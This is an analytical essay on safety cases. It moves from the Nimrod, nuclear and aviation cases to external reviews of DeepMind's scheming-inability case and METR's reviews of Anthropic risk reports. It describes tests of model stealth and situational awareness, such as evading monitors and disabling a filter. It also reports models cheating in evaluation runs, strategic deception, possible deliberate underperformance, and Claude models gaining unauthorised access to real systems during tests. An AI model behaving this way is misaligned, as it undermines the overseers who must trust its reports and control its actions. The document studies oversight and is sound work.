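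The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the safety case between 2001 and 2004. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) finished it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire risk that probably destroyed the aircraft. At the handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The MOD team didn't read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

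If QinetiQ would have signed any report, its signature was no evidence that the Nimrod was safe. A field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that changing who pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports, but QinetiQ's customer was the ministry, not BAE Systems. Haddon-Cave blamed a lax and compliant approach. He also found that many people assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A good record is real evidence, but here people relied on it and stopped looking at a design flaw that modifications had made worse.

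*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Many of the cases were long, obscure documents written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing its case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also complained that audits examined process rather than substance. Witnesses to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had described the same habit, and one, a former railway inspector, said auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The Illinois audit of AI developers risks the same failure, because it tests whether a company has followed its own framework.

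The MOD accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement of December 2009, and created an independent authority for military airworthiness. He had also wanted safety cases renamed "risk cases" and written in-house instead of by industry, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The call for in-house writing is hard to apply to AI, because the ministry had outsourced the safety analysis of an aircraft it operated, whereas the chat company both builds the model and runs the service. The company already writes its own case, though it could still leave out the engineers who maintain the filter.

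### Does the format invite the wrong answer?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is more fundamental than bad practice. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued against American adoption of safety cases. She summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an engineers' mailing-list discussion that took its title from a newspaper article. In her view, people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks reviewers are prone to it too, because they start from the author's argument and follow it.

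Her alternative is prescriptive regulation, in which the state specifies the analyses and design features that past accidents have shown to be necessary. In a later message she argued that a required process avoids the bias because the company does not choose what to tell the regulator. She added that some American companies liked safety cases because they hoped to escape rigorous procedures.

Defenders gave several replies. Tracy White, an engineer who worked with safety cases, wrote that a good case still includes the prescribed measures and must also explain why they are enough for the particular system. Another practitioner on the list accepted that the bias was real but thought it affected every form of regulation. Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked why, if the bias was such a problem, the engineers who approve designs for the FAA did not suffer from it "in spades".

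The 737 MAX has since provided an unwelcome answer to Ladkin's question, but it also weakens Leveson's position. She had cited civil aviation as proof that prescriptive rules work better, and the MAX complied with those rules. Volkswagen also followed a prescribed test exactly. A fixed procedure does limit a company's freedom to select evidence, as the drug registers do, but it can't cover a hazard that nobody has encountered. There have been few AI accidents to learn from, so it is hard to say what the state should prescribe.

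Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that confirmation bias is a weakness of current practice and tries to correct it by changing how engineers write the case. After each step of the argument, engineers must look for defeaters, or reasons the argument could be wrong, before they continue. Independent reviewers then examine the result, possibly several times during development. He shows how to apply the method to a simplified insulin pump but does not test whether it reduces bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

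Leveson's practical objections are stronger. A regulator must be able to judge any argument a company makes. She describes a European official who accepted companies' probability calculations because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how he knew the calculations were right, he had no answer. Good reviewers are also scarce. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector per rig, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. She thought a safety case regime with American staffing would amount to no oversight at all.

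She also asked for proof that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain's good safety record isn't proof, because by her account the country was ahead of others a century before it adopted the method. Six years later, three of the method's supporters largely agreed. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence poor, because the main review rested on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Their admission deserves full weight because all three work at York, where researchers developed much of the method.

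They reply that the same is true of most safety activities. Nobody can build the same railway twice, once with a safety case and once without, and companies rarely share their safety cases. They therefore suggest comparing rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers' decisions, including unfavourable ones. Attempts to quantify confidence in a whole argument are no better supported. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any proposed technique gives trustworthy results, and noted that the techniques' inventors usually offer one plausible example instead of an experiment.

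A regulator can't assume, then, that requiring safety cases will make AI safer. It also has no evidence that another method would do better.

### How British nuclear inspectors challenge a case

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, also relies on safety cases, as the Nimrod team did, but it employs inspectors to challenge them. It licenses each operator and can set points in a project that the operator may not pass without permission. Inspectors check only the parts of the case that matter most for safety, question the operator in detail and commission their own calculations where they have doubts.

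For software that protects a reactor, ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) ask for two separate kinds of support: evidence that the supplier followed good practice throughout development, and a review in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished software and assess the test programme. If the evidence of good practice is weak, the operator must compensate for it. The chat company's case currently includes no independent review.

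Inspectors' objections have changed designs. In 2009 ONR's predecessor raised a formal issue about the EPR, a French reactor proposed for Britain, because its computerised control and safety systems were too dependent on one another. Its designers, EDF and Areva, agreed to add a back-up safety system without computers. The regulator accepted the design in December 2012, more than five years after the assessment began, once the companies had resolved a final list of 31 issues.

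The designers had to answer because they could not proceed otherwise. In Volkswagen's case, the same power to withhold approval worked only after outsiders had raised doubts about the company's evidence, whereas ONR employs specialists to look for problems. This doesn't prove that British reactors are safer, and serious reactor accidents are too rare for a comparison between countries to show much.

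### What carries over to AI

Volkswagen's critics could point to a legal limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Anyone with the right instruments could measure a car against it, including people hired by neither the company nor the regulator. An AI evaluator usually has no such limit to test against. Brundage and colleagues describe standards for outside assessment as being at an early stage, with private contracts that vary from case to case and developers who can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. If outsiders got three usable answers from the chat model, the company could dispute whether they were usable, or whether three was too many. Drug regulators solved part of this problem by making companies name the outcome in advance, and an AI regulator could do the same without waiting for an agreed industry standard. The chat company, which has already set itself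 a limit of one usable answer in 10,000 requests, would need to file that limit and the scoring rules before running the tests.

The difference in speed is harder to overcome. The MAX took six years from its launch in 2011 to certification in 2017, and the EPR assessment took about as long, while an AI company may replace its model several times in a year. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, fresh reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of the rest. This seems the most workable adaptation of nuclear practice, and the older cases support its emphasis on the organisation. At both Boeing and BAE Systems, someone knew about the problem but the organisation did not pass the information on. Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier paper on AI safety cases for implying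 that arguments about organisational culture matter only for weak systems. They think a sound organisation matters even more when the system is more capable and opaque.

So far, nothing has replaced accidents as a way of showing that a regulator trusted a maker too much. The FAA trusted Boeing too much, and this became clear within two years of certification because aircraft crashes are conspicuous, investigators recover the flight data, and a second crash with the same pattern is hard to explain away. Drug regulators also keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. But someone who used the chat model to help make a weapon would try to hide it, and investigators might never connect the weapon to the model. The first clear evidence that a regulator had been too trusting could also be a catastrophe. Regulators therefore have to rely more on evidence from before release in AI than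 in aviation, although the tools for checking it are less mature.

Independent testing is easier in AI than in these industries. Repeating a drug trial takes years and exposes new patients to risk, and Boeing could not give the FAA a thousand identical aircraft for crash tests. The chat company can give an outside team an exact copy of its model, and the team can run 2,000 requests of its own in a day.

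## What can a sceptical reviewer find from the written case alone?

Outside reviewers can't test a company's internal model unless the company gives them access, so without it they have to work from what the company has written. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which reviews a safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025.

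Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Mary Phuong, the first author of DeepMind's paper, clarified its main claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end.

### DeepMind's argument

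The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. Because the argument is about ability, DeepMind doesn't have to establish what the model is inclined to do, which would be harder.

According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which means working out and using facts about its own deployment, such as which settings restrict it. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. It then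 uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, which is enough if severe harm requires both.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the tests. In one of the five stealth tests, the model handles customer support tickets and can clear more by breaking company rules, but it must not get caught. In one of the 11 awareness tests, it may have to find and switch off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email.

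The model had 50 attempts at each test. It never succeeded at eight of the awareness tests, and its best result on the others was 42%, on a test where it had to give itself access to a disabled tool. It also did poorly on three stealth tests, but it succeeded 44% and 35% of the time on the other two, which was similar to human performance. The argument therefore depends more on the awareness results, and Google cites limited situational awareness as the reason the risk of severe harm is low.

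If a model fails at a task 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. A model that succeeded 5% of the time would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries, although a failed try might alert somebody.

### What the case leaves undefined

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. It requires a developer to justify every step from the evidence to the claim. It aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The developer must refute each doubt, called a defeater, or assess the risk it leaves and explain why that risk is acceptable.

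Before examining the logic, the reviewers tried to work out which decision the case was meant to support. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They listed 14 possible purposes, from justifying a deployment to preventing regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report. Outsiders could not have used the paper to judge the launch because it came out in May, though DeepMind may have had the results earlier.

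The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. In its diagram of the case, DeepMind claims the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which would include harm by accident or through misuse. In the text, it mostly discusses scheming and qualifies the claim with "almost certainly". The paper also doesn't define severe harm, so nobody could say which incident would prove the case wrong. In another paper, DeepMind left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident, based on New York's AI law and a British government scale for security risks.

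"Internal deployment" was just as unclear. It might mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. So the reviewers wrote their own description of the system, listing 11 components, including the language model, its memory and tools, access controls, monitors and the people who approve its work. They say DeepMind tested only the language model. This is somewhat overstated, because Google ran the tests with added software that helped the model plan and reflect. But the case doesn't specify the tools, memory and permissions the model has when employees use it. These details matter because the setting can provide information or abilities that the model lacks. For example, if an engineer pastes a description of the monitoring system into a prompt, the model doesn't need to discover it.

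The case also has no clear expiry date. DeepMind expected it to cover immediate successors within four months but named no measurable sign that would show it no longer held. The company was also working to improve planning and awareness of context because they make products more useful, so ordinary product development could invalidate the case.

Each reviewer first read the paper alone, and their combined notes from that reading already contained many of the doubts they later developed. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, instead of spending time on substitutes. A regulator with the power to ask questions could do the same with much less effort.

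### Does severe harm require stealth?

The reviewers then looked for ways a model could cause severe harm without the abilities DeepMind had tested. In one of their scenarios, a coding agent with broad permissions changes the settings of a cloud service, an engineer approves the change because the summary looks plausible, and the service later fails for hospitals and airlines. The model needs only the ability to write code. This scenario refutes the claim in the diagram but not the narrower argument about scheming, so DeepMind could answer it by rewording the claim.

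A scenario that is harder to dismiss is one in which a misaligned model helping to write safety tests slightly loosens a scoring threshold, and months later a more capable successor passes the weakened test. The reviewers think this would probably require situational awareness but little stealth, because AI writes more code than people could carefully check. They rated the scenario's plausibility as low to moderate but rising, based on group discussion rather than incident data. If little stealth is needed, a model's lack of it would not protect the company, and the safety case would depend on the situational awareness tests alone.

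They also searched for historical counter-examples to DeepMind's premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single change that nobody had hidden.

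Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's is above it and refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it. Both were accidents, however, and DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate harm. A saboteur would also have to know which change would do the damage and get it approved. Accidents happen without such planning because companies make so many changes that a few bad ones will get through. But a saboteur whose change looks like an honest mistake may need no more stealth than an engineer who makes one. The examples therefore weaken the claim that a model would need *top* human-level stealth, without showing how much it would need.

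The reviewers mention one case that is closer to scheming, but only in an appendix. A trader at the French bank Société Générale deliberately hid positions that cost the bank billions of euros in 2008. This took sustained deception, but the reviewers don't consider it top-level covert skill.

### Doubts that DeepMind had already listed

Two reviewers went through every step of the argument and listed 20 defeaters. They labelled ten of these as already acknowledged by DeepMind. For example, DeepMind had noted that a model might write code too advanced for human reviewers to follow, that companies might supervise AI less strictly to save money, and that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. DeepMind considered such doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was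 acceptable.

Some of the new defeaters came from checking sources. DeepMind cited two works as evidence of expert consensus that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. The reviewers found that these works support the importance of awareness but don't establish a minimum level. One also describes alignment failures that require no awareness. In its diagram, DeepMind promised "threat modelling and examples" for the premise about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI with employees.

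They also wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities, not just one. DeepMind's argument is valid if severe harm requires both, but showing that both are missing would give some protection if that premise is wrong. This would be harder to show, because the model scored about as well as the human participants on two stealth tests, though matching those participants is still far from matching the most skilled humans.

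### How strongly the tests support the claims

For each claim, the reviewers compared how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. This is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses, but they answered in words because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did this found that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that the ratings were not directly useful.

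| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the skill that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on them | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

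The reviewers gave moderate support to the claims about the model's test performance and weak support to the claims that matter for deployment.

They gave most weight to two of the stealth tests, in which the model had to cover its tracks or word prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. A model as stealthy as top humans should have done better on both. The support-ticket test is weaker evidence of stealth ability, because a model could fail it through poor planning. Another test, in which the model tries to sway a person's decision, measures persuasion as much as stealth.

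The awareness tests have a more serious weakness. In nine of the 11, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. The chat company's 3,000 prompts built from 30 templates have the same problem. A model that understands its situation might also fail all nine because it uses tools badly. Nearly all the tests take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up over weeks through stored notes.

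The reviewers also point out circular reasoning. A model would need some situational awareness to recognise a test and deliberately fail it, so DeepMind can trust a failed awareness test only if it already assumes that the model lacks the awareness being tested. DeepMind listed this kind of underperformance as a limitation, but the reviewers found no attempt to rule it out. They describe the gap as an absence of "proof", which is too much to ask because no known test could provide it. DeepMind could still have reduced the doubt by training a copy of the model on solutions to the tasks.

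### Arguing the other side

The reviewers finished by writing three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. Unlike the "risk cases" that Buhl and colleagues suggest and Feakins and colleagues reject, it doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous.

The first counter-case attacks DeepMind's reliance on tests. The reviewers think any one of its six parts would be enough on its own if it were strong. One part is the familiar point that testing alone can't demonstrate failure rates as low as one in a billion. That objection would apply equally to every AI company's tests, however well designed. The parts about narrow coverage and deliberate failure are more useful to a reviewer because DeepMind could act on them.

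The second criticism concerns human oversight. DeepMind doesn't say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. AI can produce more output than people can read, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. The reviewers also cite DeepMind's own decision test, in which current models swayed people 35–56% of the time without detection. If a model can mislead the people who supervise it, their supervision is weaker than the case assumes.

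The third counter-case, that testing a model is not enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it, goes furthest beyond the list of defeaters. For instance, the company must control changes between the tested version and later ones, protect the test software from the model, and give someone the authority to stop a deployment. The CrowdStrike outage supports the point about controlling changes, since one update caused a product that customers had trusted for years to fail. Here the exercise did expose a gap that checking the argument line by line had missed, which is modest evidence for having outsiders argue the opposite case.

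In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommended external "safety-case red-teamers" whose explicit goal would be to find flaws, arguing that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They also examined a fragment of a cyber-misuse case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If a challenger lowers confidence in just one part to 70%, confidence in the whole falls to about 67%. An outsider can therefore greatly reduce confidence in a case by finding one weak step.

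The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and a developer can reduce the effect by supporting the same claim in several different ways. The DeepMind review also only weakly confirms that outsiders are needed, because Barrett led both projects and DeepMind had found half of the defeaters itself. The outsiders' main contribution may have been to insist that DeepMind answer the doubts it had listed.

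### Did the reviewers ask too much?

The reviewers judged the paper as if it supported a deployment decision, but DeepMind could reply that the paper was exploratory research. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, says that its capability thresholds for misalignment are "intended for illustration only" and have no explicit criteria for accepting risk. A research paper can reasonably leave out a hazard log or a list of everyone who may use the model.

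DeepMind was also unusually open. The reviewers praise it for publishing a clear argument, making its tests public and listing many of the argument's weaknesses. They would have had far less to criticise if it had published only a table of scores, and they acknowledge that public criticism might discourage other developers from publishing safety cases.

The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. Some of their complaints are about form. For example, they fault the case for attaching evidence directly to a claim, which departs from the Assurance 2.0 notation. Leaving out the explanation that links the two can hide a bad inference, but the omission isn't itself evidence that the model is dangerous.

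The research defence weakened as Google relied more on the argument. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) still called the approach exploratory. It also reported that outside evaluators had found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness. An argument that a company uses to discount an outside warning should meet a higher standard than one offered as an illustration.

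In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the exploratory misalignment levels with a formal threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Models that reach it get periodic assessments of misalignment risk and, if necessary, extra safeguards. Google deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's thresholds. The judgement that a model lacks these abilities now helps determine which checks it receives, so the reviewers' objections matter more for Gemini 2.5 Pro's successors than they did for the original paper.

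### What a reader can't check

Reading DeepMind's written case was enough to show that its claim was too broad, its citations didn't support a key premise, and nine of its tests were nearly the same. These findings hold whether or not anyone trusts the company. A better-written case could fix the first two problems, and new tests could fix the third.

But the reviewers had to take the reported scores as given. Their ratings of "moderate" and "weak" describe what the results would show if accurate and complete. The third counter-case includes the possibility that the test software was faulty or that the model tampered with it, but the reviewers could not check either. They also couldn't find out whether DeepMind had run other tests that went badly, or whether staff supervised the model as the argument assumes.

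A careful reader can sometimes find something in the written case to question. Google's Gemini 3 Pro report refers to five stealth tests in one passage and four in another, and it counts one success out of four. If a test was left out, the reason could be innocent, such as the cost of recruiting human participants, or the test could have produced an unwelcome result. The report also says that the newer model often scored lower than its predecessor. The scores alone don't show whether the model's abilities declined in those areas, Google drew them out less well, or the model held back.

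Because DeepMind made its tests public, outsiders with access to a released version of the model could have rerun them. The reviewers don't report doing so. Matching scores would have made error or fabrication less likely, though the public version might differ from the one employees use. A rerun would not have revealed tests that DeepMind never published.

Even after four person-months, a similar review of the chat company's case would find the narrow range of its requests but not the four undisclosed sets. Reading the case therefore does little to reduce q, the probability of misreporting, and the 1/q limit still applies however sound the argument becomes. A detailed case can help indirectly, because if the company states in writing how many sets it ran, an employee or a later auditor can show that the statement is false.

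The reviewers recommend letting trusted outsiders run tests themselves, read transcripts and logs, and watch the monitors operate. Where a developer can't allow that, they ask for representative logs, examples of failures, and evidence that the controls described in the case were in use.

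## What have reviewers with inside access been able to confirm?

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has had some inside access at Anthropic since 2025. By November 2026 it had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In these reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases, Anthropic argues, largely from its own evidence, that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR reviews them as an evaluator, and said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything.

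### The first review and the assurance checklist

Anthropic wrote the first report partly as practice for commitments it might later make, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The company claimed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use, was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning its successors' training data.

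METR's reviewers worked on the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) from August to October. They read the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, and samples of data from earlier safety tests. They also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, which listed assumptions that the argument depended on and that outsiders could not easily check. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to draw out performance close to the best that staff had seen. The last was a catch-all assumption that the company had shared everything its researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

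The chat company could silently leave four sets of requests out of its safety case. But if a reviewer used a checklist like this to ask whether it had run any unreported tests, the company would have to disclose them or lie in writing.

METR had first used such a checklist with OpenAI, for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR ran its own tests and concluded, partly from an AI review of the model's written reasoning, that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers then made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. So even though METR did the testing, it relied partly on OpenAI's word to interpret the results.

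At Anthropic, the checklist led to a correction. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read that text for signs of bad intent. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible, and someone reading only the company's finished report would have had no reason to question that. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside the company.

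METR could not directly check other answers, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched. It completed only one such interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency.

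METR agreed that the risk was low and thought the evidence rigorous enough to support that conclusion. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic revised its report. The main remaining disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 might pursue bad aims, or recognise a test, without writing anything down, so Anthropic's tests might have missed this behaviour.

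### March 2026: agreement with weaker support

Anthropic made the same claim for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied the unredacted text and another internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR dropped two significant and six minor objections because of Anthropic's revisions.

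This time METR was "uncertain" about a central claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought the model could probably tell that many of the scenarios were artificial. Outside tests had also found misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In METR's own measurements, Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although the set-up and the methods for detecting cheating differed between the two models. None of these findings showed that the model had a coherent hidden aim.

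Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and the model had probably done worse than the company reported. Weaker concealment is reassuring in itself, but the mistake also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. That is a sensible response, since a mistake that overstated the risk still shows that the company's checks let mistakes through.

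METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### May 2026: a sound conclusion on inadequate evidence

Two months later METR reviewed a different argument about the same model. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, because it understands AI research best, and argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work could no longer settle this because the model scored near the maximum on them, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

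METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the employee survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at zero, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low.

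At first, three of the 16 participants thought a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR, which saw only summaries of these exchanges, had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, but it pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey.

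Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, which is also a form of selection. Some employees may have misread the question and been too worried as a result, while others may have been too relaxed. The follow-up could correct only the first kind of mistake.

Anthropic then disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company wrote that this person "was clearly answering something different". It had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. The missing answer belonged to someone whose first response had pointed towards higher risk, and the company was using the survey to rule that risk out. METR classed the miscount as a significant issue, though losing one answer out of 16 hardly changes the statistics.

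The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title named the capability level at stake, and its key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these minor faults. It was more concerned that employees might be poor judges of the question, because its own randomised trials had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

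Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, but METR replied that AI could dramatically speed up progress well before that. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, instead of assuming it.

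METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model couldn't do this kind of work, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it substantially automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had privately supplied more evidence, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR found this helpful but not enough. Based on the risk report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

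The evidence from public use is strong for this particular claim. If Opus 4.6 could have replaced researchers, many customers would have had an obvious reason to use it that way, and some would have talked about it. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the release would not have had that evidence yet. It also can't exist for a model used only inside a company, where automated AI research would probably begin. In both situations the argument would have depended much more on the survey, and METR said it would then have asked for far more information and might have rated some of the faults as critical.

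METR's review improved Anthropic's report, but METR still considered the evidence inadequate. It published one review of the text as it stood on 27 April and another of the version it expected after revision, in which Anthropic would acknowledge the missing answer. The second review dropped one significant and one minor issue. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report's claim nor the review covered.

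### The incident that the first search missed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

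That search overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the set in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

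Anthropic discovered the fourth incident itself, because it was preparing for METR's scrutiny. An outside reviewer can therefore improve the evidence before reading any of it, since staff who must hand over a complete set of records have to work out what that set includes. The chat company might find its missing test results in the same way, if it had mislaid them rather than hidden them.

The incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model METR reviewed in March and May. METR's remark in March about the lack of major incidents remains accurate, because it concerned public use and this incident happened in a test before release. Because the model believed it was in a simulation, the incident is weaker evidence of bad intent than of poor controls. Still, it was relevant to METR's assessment of Opus 4.6's behaviour, and METR did not know about it. Anthropic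 could not have told METR because the company did not know either.

Anthropic later disclosed other slips itself. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second general risk report, notes an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, an automated filter. Anthropic revised its rating for chemical and biological risks after finding the gap.

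### Autumn 2026: more access, less published evidence

METR's access did not increase steadily. In September METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, mainly using information that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

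The next month METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on the company's internal version of the report. They made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions.

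The November work was much larger. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This was more than six person-months, compared with about four for the outside review of DeepMind's written case. The METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, much as employees could.

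In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

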